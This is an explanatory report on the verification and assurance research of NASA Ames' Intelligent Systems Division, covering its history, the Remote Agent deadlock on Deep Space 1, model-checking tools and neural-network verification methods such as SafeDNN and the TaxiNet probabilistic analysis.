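# NASA Ames Intelligent Systems Division: verification and assurance of autonomous systems

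## What is the Intelligent Systems Division, and why does it work on assurance?

The Intelligent Systems Division is a computer science research organisation at NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California. Its researchers write software for spacecraft, aircraft, robots and mission control, and some specialise in checking whether such software is trustworthy. More than 300 people work there under acting chief Richard Papasin, according to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division*. The division, designated Code TI within Ames, belongs to the Exploration Technology Directorate (Code T), which also includes the center's supercomputing and human systems divisions, according to NASA's *Ames Leadership*.

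Many of the division's projects are autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose their own actions to reach given goals without step-by-step human commands. NASA wants them where people cannot react in time. During a launch, the decision to abort may have to come within seconds. NASA's *Exploration Research*, a 2005 division report, argued for on-board fault management because a faulty spacecraft far from Earth cannot wait to send data to the ground and receive instructions. Since nobody can review the machine's decision in these cases before it takes effect, people need confidence in the machine beforehand. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, together with the work that produces that confidence.

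The division has four research areas. Autonomous Systems and Robotics covers automated planning, robots, flight control and drilling. NASA's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics (ASR) Overview* (2024) lists over 30 projects and more than $32 million in resources for the area. Collaborative and Assistant Systems makes the information tools that mission teams share. Discovery and Systems Health works to understand and predict the condition of engineered systems, and also researches machine learning, quantum computing and computational materials. Robust Software Engineering does most of the assurance research. NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* lists 37 members in the group and an acting lead, Sandy Lozito.

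NASA's accounts of this structure conflict. *Richard Papasin*, an official NASA biography, lists three technical areas: Aerospace Computing Innovations, Autonomous Systems and Robotics, and Mission Critical Software. The four-area structure is better supported, since the 2005 report already used the same four names.

### From a branch to Code TI

Ames began this line of research in 1982, in a Space Technology Branch within its Space Science Division. The group then changed names and directorates several times. NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division History* dates these changes as follows.

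| From | Name | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Space Technology Branch | SSR |
| August 1984 | Information Sciences Office | SI |
| June 1985 | Information Sciences Office | RI |
| June 1990 | Information Sciences Division | FI |
| September 1994 | Computational Sciences Division | IC |
| April 2005 | Intelligent Systems Division | TI |

NASA's *Software*, an older page, dates the start of the Computational Sciences Division to 1991. The 1994 date is probably more reliable because it comes with a month, a code and a parent directorate.

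The Information Sciences Division formed in 1990 with three branches, including the Artificial Intelligence Research Branch under Peter Friedland and Monte Zweben. A description of the division from that year called intelligent systems "feasible and credible as they are demonstrated in real operational environments". By the end of the decade, Ames also had a team of researchers using mathematics to look for cases in which such systems would fail.

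Henry Lum led the organisation from its beginnings until October 1994. Eight chiefs followed in less than four years before Peter Norvig took over in August 1998. Norvig, who later directed research at Google, headed the Computational Sciences Division until May 2001; the résumé on his site gives the same title and years. According to Stanford HAI's *Peter Norvig*, he was NASA's senior computer scientist and received the agency's Exceptional Achievement Award in 2001. The Remote Agent, an AI system, took control of a spacecraft in May 1999, during Norvig's term, and failed once in flight.

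David Korsmeyer, chief from 2003 to 2012, oversaw the change to the division's present name. David Alfano was chief from September 2016 to September 2025. Misty Davies, whom NASA lists among the members of Robust Software Engineering, then served until June 2026. Her successor, acting chief Papasin, joined Ames as a software engineering intern in 1992 and led Collaborative and Assistant Systems for more than thirteen years.

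Two other changes in 2026 affect the division less directly. In May NASA merged its aeronautics and space technology directorates, which both fund work at the division, into one Research and Technology Mission Directorate. NASA (2026) said the realignment would involve no reduction in force and no programme cancellations. NASA (2026) also reported that on 24 August Ames held the largest swearing-in of civil servants in its history, but did not say how many were sworn in or which divisions they joined.

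### RIACS and the contractors

Many of the division's researchers were not NASA employees. On 6 June 1983 the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a consortium of universities, established the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science (RIACS) at Ames and ran it under contract with NASA, according to *Activities of the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science*. The institute later worked under a five-year cooperative agreement. *RIACS*, another NASA record, describes USRA as a bridge between the agency and the academic community.

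RIACS grew fast while Ames was preparing to fly the Remote Agent. According to its annual report for October 1998 to September 1999, its scientific staff grew from 3 two years earlier to 13 at the start of the year and 20 at the end. Three of them, Ari Jonsson, Pandurang Nayak and Barney Pell, worked on the Remote Agent, and Nayak was deputy lead of the flight experiment. Bernd Fischer, SeungJoon Park, Charles Pecheur and Willem Visser worked on automated software engineering. Their team's tasks that year included checking the models behind an Ames planner and verifying Livingstone, the Remote Agent's fault diagnosis system. Because RIACS employed both people who built the autonomous software and people who looked for errors in it, those looking for errors had real flight software to practise on.

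Commercial contractors now do much of the work. In August 2024 Autonomous Systems and Robotics had a workforce equivalent to 43 full-time civil servants and 70 contractors. Contractors most outnumbered civil servants in its Intelligent Robotics Group, by about 41 to 8. Stinger Ghaffarian Technologies first won the main support contract in 2008. The firm kept the contract in 2014, and the engineering company KBR bought the firm in 2018, according to Washington Technology's *NASA taps incumbent KBR for $400M research support contract* (2020). NASA awarded KBR the current version in 2020, with a ceiling of $400 million over up to eight years. Eleven partner organisations, including the research foundation of San José State University, work under KBR, according to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division Contractors*. In June 2025 Ames said it intended to extend the contract by two years without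 a competition, Edwards (2025) reported for the trade site GovConWire.

This mixture makes the division's size hard to track. NASA's *Intelligence Report* reported about 250 civil servants and contractors in 2004–05. In January 2009, NASA counted about 300 people, including student interns. An earlier, summer 2026 version of NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division* gave "over 400", also including interns, while the newer version gives "300+" without a breakdown. The lower figure may reflect a different way of counting, so it is not evidence of a cut.

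### What needed assuring

AutoClass, an early success of AI research at Ames, sorts data into classes by statistical inference, without labelled examples. USRA credited it with being the first AI software to make a published astronomical discovery, in a statement that SpaceWar ran as *USRA Research Institute For Advanced Computer Science Celebrates 25th Anniversary* (2008). Such a program can find a class that exists in the data but not in the sky, and the result of that mistake is an incorrect paper.

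Mission staff used a planning tool called MAPGEN to schedule the daily science activities of the Mars Exploration Rovers. A mistake in it could have wasted a day on Mars or lost a rover. Engineers built MAPGEN by combining a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with EUROPA, an Ames framework descended from the Remote Agent that constructs plans from models of a spacecraft's systems, surroundings and goals. People worked alongside the planner, but its plans were only as safe as the model behind them. If the model understated the power that an instrument draws, every plan that used the instrument would carry the same error.

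The Prognostics Center of Excellence studies how to predict when a component will fail. Overestimating a component's remaining life is the more dangerous error, because it leaves a worn part in service. The center publishes datasets from batteries, engines and other equipment that ran until they wore out, either in the laboratory or in simulation, and researchers elsewhere use them to test their own prediction methods. The division also releases its prognostics software, ProgPy, for free. ProgPy was a joint winner of NASA's Software of the Year award for 2024, according to NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division Awards*.

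Astrobee is a set of free-flying robots that share the cabin of the International Space Station with the crew. They can measure sound levels, take inventory and carry cameras, and astronauts or ground controllers can also operate them remotely. Aerospace America reported that teams at Ames and NASA's Johnson Space Center have combined data from a simulated Astrobee with telemetry from the vehicle's own systems to trace the root cause of anomalous readings. The project behind that demonstration is meant for spacecraft with no crew aboard to check the diagnosis.

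Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy is software that lets a group of satellites share information and coordinate tasks, so that operators can command the group as one. It flew on Starling, a mission of four small satellites in low Earth orbit, and its developers planned simulations with up to 100 spacecraft. Checking each satellite alone would not be enough, because two satellites can each follow their instructions correctly and still clash if one acts on information that the other has already changed.

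### Why testing falls short

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with what the engineers expected. This suits conventional spacecraft fairly well, because a large team of operators writes each time-ordered sequence of commands in advance and makes sure it satisfies every known operating constraint. An autonomous planner instead receives goals and composes the sequence itself, under conditions that the operators do not know exactly. The RIACS report described the Remote Agent's ability to "synthesize new untested sequences in response to unexpected situations" as a perceived risk.

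A planner that picks one of ten actions at each of twenty steps can produce 10²⁰ possible sequences, and testing a million of them every second would take about three million years. No sensible planner would produce most of these sequences, but engineers cannot know beforehand which of the others a mission will need. Timing adds more cases to test, since two programs of twenty steps each, running side by side, can interleave in about 138 billion different orders, and each test run covers only one. Hardware faults add still more. According to the 2005 division report, engineers could not simply list every situation and program a response to each, because propulsion, life support, avionics and power generation affect one another.

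Testing is still useful. It catches common errors with little effort, and a test on real hardware can expose something that nobody included in the model. NASA presents the mathematical methods of Robust Software Engineering as a complement to testing.

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that the requirements and the system serve the intended purpose. For example, a rover's specification might require the planner to keep the battery above 30 per cent when the rover needs 40 per cent to survive the night. A planner that always keeps the battery above 30 per cent would pass verification, and only validation would catch the error in the specification.

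Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software and systems. The most important one in the division's early history is model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a stated property holds. This reduces the problem of numbers described above, because many sequences lead to the same state. A model with twenty on/off switches has only about a million states, however many orders there are in which to flip them. But each further switch doubles the number of states, so researchers usually have to work on an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only the details needed for a check. They often write the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or within a time limit, such as "Whenever the battery falls below 30 per cent, the drill stops within five seconds".

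Early evidence suggested that the extra effort could be worthwhile. The software engineering team that included the RIACS researchers studied DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell used to schedule applications in certain business aircraft. Testing had missed an error in DEOS's time partitioning, the mechanism that reserves a share of the processor for each application. The team developed a systematic way to prepare the software so that model checking would find the error. One error in one system is little evidence of how many others testing or model checking would miss.

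Some conditions cannot be checked by any analysis on the ground. For these, engineers can add a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The decision about whether to fly also has to take test results, proofs and monitoring plans into account together. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

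The Robust Software Engineering group has built tools across this range. Java PathFinder analyses Java programs, FRET helps engineers state requirements precisely enough for a computer to check, and AdvoCATE helps them write safety cases. NASA now describes autonomy and artificial intelligence as a new target for the group's verification work, though the 2005 report already listed a project on verifying and validating flight control software that contained neural networks.

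## What did the Remote Agent's failure in flight show about checking autonomous software?

Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the Remote Agent to run a spacecraft from goals instead of detailed commands. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including the Remote Agent and an ion engine. Operators could ask it, for example, to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and keep the engine thrusting for 90 per cent of the time. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) described the three components that turned such goals into action.

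The planner started from the goals and the current state of the spacecraft, and searched for a set of tasks that would achieve the goals without breaking any constraint in its model. If a goal was to photograph an asteroid, the model required the camera to point at it, so the planner added a turn. The executive then carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran several tasks at once and checked that the spacecraft stayed in the state each task needed. If it could neither complete nor repair a plan, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

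Livingstone, the third component, diagnosed faults. It tracked the executive's commands, compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware, and looked for combinations of component states that could explain the readings, given those commands. In one simulated fault, the spacecraft pointed slightly the wrong way because a thruster valve had apparently stuck closed. Livingstone could narrow the fault only to two valves, so it recommended a control mode that would work whichever one had stuck.

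The spacecraft's managers did not have to trust the Remote Agent completely, because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable it. This "safety net" protected the spacecraft but could not ensure that the Remote Agent would finish its work. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, reasoned that with the safety net in place, the software could harm the spacecraft only by using up memory, processor time or communications capacity, or by issuing an improper command. Testers ran a script that deliberately consumed those resources, and engineers reviewed the commands from normal runs.

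### The check in 1997

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at Ames checked part of its executive with SPIN, a Bell Labs model checker for software that runs several processes at once. SPIN could not read Lisp, the Remote Agent's programming language, so the researchers rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as a 500-line model in SPIN's language. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reported the results in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

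The model covered the executive's lock table. A task that needs the camera on first locks that condition, so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background process called a daemon compares the table with the actual state of the spacecraft and interrupts any task that depends on a failed condition. The researchers checked whether every task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition eventually stops whenever that condition fails. They wrote the second property in temporal logic.

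The check exposed five errors. One only made some code run twice, but the other four appeared when processes interleaved in unexpected ways. For example, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task would end with the lock in place. The daemon could also miss a change in the spacecraft's state and go to sleep. The Remote Agent's programmers said they probably would not have found these errors without the check.

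Each SPIN run took at most 20 seconds and covered up to about 200,000 states, but building the model took 12 person-weeks and verifying it took about one week. The researchers simplified the code informally and did not prove that the model kept every error in the original. All five errors found were real errors in the Lisp code, but the model could have left others out.

### The flight in May 1999

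The team relied on conventional testing to formally qualify the Remote Agent for flight. The most realistic test equipment could not run faster than real time, and on one such machine the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. They therefore ran most tests on faster, cruder simulators.

A spacecraft fault on 6 May and preparations for an asteroid encounter left the experiment with one of its three scheduled weeks. The project skipped a 12-hour trial run and went straight to the main two-day experiment. At 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken control. The team soon became worried because its planner was searching differently than it had on the ground. They later found that the spacecraft had a different list of asteroids, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. The Remote Agent then replanned around a simulated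 camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

Around 7:00 am on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut down the engine as expected. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. Controllers used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the experiment, with about 70 per cent of its objectives met.

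By late that afternoon the team had traced the problem to a deadlock, a state in which concurrent processes wait for one another and none can proceed. They quickly wrote a patch, and overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new run but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough. Before the flight, the Remote Agent's own review board had rejected six of the last ten proposed changes for a similar reason. Each change meant altering software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was no time to repeat them all.

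On Friday 21 May the Remote Agent therefore flew with a known deadlock still in its code. The team thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours and had prepared a procedure in case it did. It did not recur, but a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of the engine's state. This did no harm, and the run completed the remaining objectives. When Bernard and colleagues reported in 2000, they had still not found the cause of the lost message. They placed it somewhere in the software connecting the Remote Agent to the spacecraft, which even a perfect check of the executive would not have covered.

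### How two tasks came to wait for each other

Two tasks in the executive coordinated by sending each other signals. A counter recorded how many signals the first task had received. Before going to sleep, the first task compared the counter with the last value it had stored. If the counter had changed, a signal had arrived while the task was busy, so it carried on working. Otherwise it went to sleep until the next signal. Suppose that both numbers are 5:

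1. The first task compares the numbers, finds no new signal and is about to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, the processor switches to the second task, which sends a signal. The counter rises to 6, but the first task is not yet asleep, so there is nothing to wake.
3. The second task goes to sleep until the first task replies.
4. The first task resumes where it left off and goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.

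The first task is now waiting for a signal that has already come, and the second is waiting for a reply that the first will send only after waking, so neither can proceed. This is a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

The fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. It must cover both the comparison and going to sleep, so that the second task's signal cannot arrive between them. If the signal arrives before the comparison, the counter reads 6 and the first task stays awake. If it arrives after the first task is asleep, that task wakes up.

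Testing was unlikely to find this error because the gap between steps 1 and 4 is tiny and testers do not control when the processor switches tasks. The error did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed. A model checker tries every possible switch, including the unlikely one that triggers the error.

The error that stopped the experiment was also in ordinary concurrent code, of a kind that any multitasking program might contain, and had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, had spent much effort defending the system's reasoning, because many AI researchers thought on-board deduction would be too slow for a machine that has to react in real time.

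### The weekend experiment

When the software group at Ames heard about the failure, they offered to help. On Friday 21 May the Remote Agent team gave them the source code without identifying the error, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish by Monday, before the people who knew the answer came back from mission control. They called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with those people, though they knew the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

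One team read the code and extracted about 700 questionable lines. On Saturday they gave these lines to a second team without pointing out the suspected error. By Sunday morning the second team had written a simplified version in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed after the 1997 check. At that time Java PathFinder translated Java programs into SPIN's language. SPIN then found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

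The result is less impressive than it sounds, because people had done most of the searching. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* puts the suspect subsystem at 10,000 lines of Lisp, so the first team had set aside about 93 per cent of it before any model checking began. Members of both teams also noticed that the code resembled the daemon from 1997, which had the same gap between checking for a signal and going to sleep. This gave the second team a strong clue, despite the precautions. The model checker confirmed the suspicion by producing an exact sequence of steps that led to the deadlock. The experiment did not establish that the model checker could have found the error in the whole executive without help.

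The researchers had found the same mistake two years earlier, and Havelund and colleagues gave two reasons why this did not prevent the failure. The 1997 work was a trial of the technology, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole Remote Agent. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The second reason is more fundamental because even a complete check in 1997 would have missed code that did not yet exist. Someone would have had to repeat the check as the software changed, which was hardly practical when each model took months of work.

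### Tools that check the program itself

The researchers concluded that they should stop translating programs by hand. The first Java PathFinder automated the translation for a large part of the Java language, but Java's objects were awkward to express in SPIN's language. The group then rebuilt it as a model checker with its own Java virtual machine, which runs a program's compiled form, called bytecode, directly. The new version stores each state it reaches and does not explore the same one twice. It also goes back to try other choices, such as letting a different task run next.

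Some modelling is still involved. *jpf-concurrent* (2012) describes how users can replace a Java library class with a simpler substitute, or pass some operations to an ordinary virtual machine, where Java PathFinder does not check them. Both options reduce the work, but the result depends on the substitute or the unchecked code being correct.

Running a program on particular inputs also leaves the other inputs unexplored. Symbolic PathFinder, an extension of Java PathFinder, uses symbols in place of numbers and records a path condition, the set of constraints that inputs must satisfy for the program to follow a given path. Take a program that decides whether a rover may drill:

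```
left = charge - cost;
if (left < 30) return;
startDrill();
```

If the charge is C and the energy use is K, the program has two paths. It returns early when C − K < 30 and starts the drill when C − K ≥ 30. To check that the rover never starts drilling with a charge below 30, Symbolic PathFinder adds C < 30 to the second path's condition and uses a constraint solver to look for values that satisfy both. One such pair is C = 20 and K = −15. Negative energy use makes no physical sense, but a sign error elsewhere in the software could produce it, and few testers would think to try it. The method has trouble with loops, which can create an unlimited number of paths, and with arithmetic that the solver cannot handle.

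Researchers can also check a large system in parts. A part rarely works correctly in every possible environment, so they must assume something about how the rest of the system behaves. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they show that component M₁ has a property P whenever its environment satisfies an assumption A, and separately that component M₂ satisfies A. The two together therefore have property P, and researchers do not have to explore their combined states.

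The hard part is finding A. Researchers at Ames automated this with a learning algorithm that proposes an assumption and tests it with a model checker. If M₁ can still violate P under the assumption, the algorithm makes the assumption stricter. If M₁ passes but M₂ breaks the assumption, the model checker tests whether the behaviour of M₂ that broke it makes M₁ violate P. If it does, the system has a real error. If it doesn't, the algorithm relaxes the assumption to allow that behaviour. The process ends for finite models, but in bad cases the learned assumption is as complicated as the component it stands for, so the method makes checking no easier.

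IKOS, another tool from the division, analyses programs in C and C++, the languages of much flight software. For each point in the program, it calculates a range that is certain to include every value a variable can take there, rather than exploring individual states. If an array has ten places, numbered 0 to 9, and the index always lies between 0 and 9, the program cannot read outside the array at that point. If IKOS can only establish a range of 0 to 10, it issues a warning, which may be a false alarm because the index might never reach 10. This loss of precision lets IKOS handle much larger programs. But IKOS checks for memory and arithmetic errors, so it would not have been the right tool for finding the Remote Agent's deadlock.

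### State explosion and the cost of models

Critics of model checking have long pointed to state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as programs get larger. Even the small piece of code behind the deadlock had this problem, because its signal counter could rise forever, leaving no finite set of states to explore. For the weekend experiment, the researchers made the counter return to 0 after 2. This was enough to show the deadlock, but it would be unsafe in a program where three signals could arrive between two comparisons. The counter would return to its old value, and the task would fail to detect the signals.

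The group later built a tool that replaced the counter with true-or-false facts, such as whether the task's stored value equals the counter. The tool used an automatic prover to work out how each step of the program changes these facts. The resulting model includes every behaviour of the original program, so any error of the kind the user is checking for also appears in the model. The model may also include behaviours that the original does not have, so some errors found in it may not be real.

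Java PathFinder combined such abstractions with other techniques. It compressed stored states, which cut memory use by a factor of about ten, and treated two states as the same if they differed only in where objects were stored in memory. Lowry reported that the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. At those rates, the suspect subsystem's 10,000 lines would have taken one person 333 days in 1997 and 10 days in 2002. The International Space Station's 1.7 million lines would still have taken 1,700 days at the 2002 rate, and state explosion makes it doubtful that the method would have worked as well on a program of that size.

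Large language models (LLMs) have since made another formal method, mathematical proof, easier to use. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs suit these models well because a small, reliable program can reject any incorrect proof. Anthropic and the company Theorem then applied this idea, using Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

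Much of the saving came from reusing existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that a program built from such a test would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), far more than people could write or read. Such a proof avoids state explosion because it does not have to visit states one by one. Working on compiled code also avoids the hand translation that took most of the time in 1997.

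These proofs would not have caught the Remote Agent's error, because they cover only single-threaded programs, in which no other task can interrupt at the wrong moment. But AI has also made it easier to look for race conditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a Claude model formalise the code of a software kit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

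Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, welcomed this as a way to find bugs but warned that it does not show a program to be correct. A proof covers only the model and the specification that somebody chose. For example, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, revealed a memory error in the runtime software underneath it.

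SPIN looks for deadlocks by default, so nobody had to specify that two of the Remote Agent's tasks must not wait for each other forever. But before SPIN could check that tasks stop when a condition they rely on fails, people who understood the lock table had to decide that this rule mattered and write it down.

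## How can a system that contains a neural network be checked?

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by factors called weights and adds up the results. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. The researchers who analysed the Remote Agent's deadlock could identify the lines of Lisp that caused it, but when a network mistakes a shadow for the edge of a taxiway, the error comes from thousands or millions of weights acting together. An engineer can read all of them without learning what the network will do with the next image.

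Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that networks learn from examples, often without the written requirements that engineers produce for other safety-critical software. For example, an engineer can require an aircraft to stay within 8 metres of a taxiway's centre line, but cannot list every arrangement of pixels that shows an aircraft 3 metres to the left of the line.

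### Networks that learned in flight

In the 2000s, researchers at Ames worked on neural networks that kept changing after take-off. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put one into the controls of a modified F-15. A conventional controller used a model of the aircraft to convert the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. If damage made the aircraft respond differently from the model, the network learned a correction. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes tests in 2006 in which the network learned in real time while the flight control system introduced failures.

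Testing such a controller before the flight is not enough, because it changes slightly during the flight. He, Lee and Davies add that the pilot and the controller may adapt to each other in harmful ways.

*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann, describes software meant to measure, moment by moment, how far to trust a controller's neural network. The software treats the network's weights as uncertain, works out from the training so far how likely different weights are, and uses this to calculate an error bar around the network's output. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within the error bar with a probability of 95 per cent.

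Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a flight in which a canard, a small control surface in front of the wing, got stuck. The range was narrow before the failure and widened sharply after it. By the time of the pilot's later commands, it was much narrower again because the network had adapted. The widening gives a warning when the network is least reliable, but engineers still have to decide how wide the range may become before someone switches the network off.

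### Rules from neuron values

A network that stays fixed after training is easier to analyse. Corina Păsăreanu, Divya Gopinath and colleagues at Ames study such networks in the SafeDNN project. In many of these networks, a neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged (it is "on") and replaces a negative sum with zero (it is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is linear arithmetic, so a pattern of on and off neurons can serve as the condition in a rule.

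Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts pairs of numbers, x₁ and x₂, into two classes. One neuron in its first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₁ + x₂. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, then x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. In that case, the example's weights give class 1 a score of 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and class 2 a score of −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is negative. The network therefore assigns class 1 to every input that meets the two conditions, including inputs that nobody has tested.

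A larger network has too many patterns to try one by one. The researchers instead run it on many examples, record which neurons in a layer are on, and use a learning algorithm to find short patterns that always accompany the same output. A solver then tries to prove that each pattern guarantees its output. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers make the pattern stricter and try again.

They applied the method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each to choose between five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In one network, they found a pattern that accompanied "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 of 384,221 example situations. They proved a stricter version of the rule linking the pattern to this advice within five minutes. Such a pattern can also split a long proof in two, much as assume-guarantee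 reasoning splits a program. The first part shows that certain inputs produce the pattern, and the second shows that the pattern produces the advice. For one safety property, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7.

The rules can partly make up for the missing requirements. One rule showed that, for an intruder at a particular distance, angle and heading, neither aircraft's speed affected the advice. Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed that this behaviour was correct and said it was new to them. Their judgement was necessary because a rule taken from a network describes what the network does, and rules from a badly trained network would be just as provable.

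### How large a network can a proof cover?

Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), but a 2019 attempt to prove another safety property directly had not finished after 12 hours. An annual competition has since tracked the progress of verification tools. Each question specifies a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and a tool must either prove that the condition always holds or find a counterexample within a time limit. Many questions concern small disturbances, such as whether the label a network gives an image can change when the brightness of each pixel shifts by up to 1/255 of the full scale.

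The best tools calculate upper and lower bounds for each neuron. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tools split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and calculate the bounds again. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *NNV3* that exact analysis can become intractable because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons whose state the bounds don't determine. With 30 such neurons, there may be about a billion cases. Their tool now also has a mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

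Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. Some questions about it let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same network was still the largest a year later. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. But only 18 questions concerned the largest network, so the overall score is little evidence about networks of that size. The two networks in the benchmark for vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of large language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark, which mixed vision transformers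 with networks of other designs, included networks with up to 68 million parameters.

The best tool can also run out of time on much smaller image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds per question, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six networks, even though their training was meant to make them provably robust. AI is helping researchers write such tools faster. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude to build the runner-up in two months. That tool settled 3,108 questions, but it also relies on splitting problems into cases.

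Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that directly verifying large foundation models, such as large language models, faces severe problems of scale and specification. They prefer to prove properties of the smaller, well-specified components around such a model. A network's excellent scores do not make the whole system safe, because an error that is harmless in one system may be dangerous in another.

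A network that guides an aircraft by camera takes pixels as input, but the requirement it must meet concerns the aircraft's position. One benchmark in the competition connects the two with a second network, which generates taxiway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, so a proof is feasible. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

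### TaxiNet: a table in place of the network

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a perception network, a neural network that estimates the state of the world from sensor data. It takes a colour image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft should never be more than 8 metres from the line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

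In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network in their model of the system with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. They did not try to prove anything about the network's weights. The size of this table, a probabilistic abstraction, depends on the number of possible estimates and not on the number of weights, so the network can be any size.

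The researchers divided the aircraft's distance from the line into five bands and its heading into three: left, straight and right. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known correct answers. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet estimated "straight" for 4,748 of these. The probability of a correct estimate when the aircraft is heading straight is therefore 4,748 ÷ 7,035, or 0.675. The other probabilities are calculated in the same way.

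| Actual heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The researchers combined this table and a similar one for position with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. At each step, the chain draws an estimate from the tables, looks up the controller's response and moves the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the total probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway.

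For example, an aircraft that is centred and heading straight needs no correction, but mistaken estimates cause the controller to turn it right with a probability of 0.27. The aircraft is then one band to the right of centre and heading further right. With a probability of 0.20, the controller fails to turn it back and it drifts into the outermost band. With a probability of 0.17, the controller fails again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The product of these probabilities is about 0.009, so in the model the aircraft has a nearly 1 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway on the right within three steps. The same sequence on the left is far less likely, because TaxiNet rarely misjudges a left heading. Longer runs can lead to an error in many more ways, but the model checker needed less than 0.1 seconds to analyse 30 steps.

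Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the SafeDNN method to build a runtime monitor. They looked for rules that use neuron values in the three layers before TaxiNet's output to predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers one of these rules, the system ignores the estimate and takes another image. In their model, the system stops after rejecting ten images in a row.

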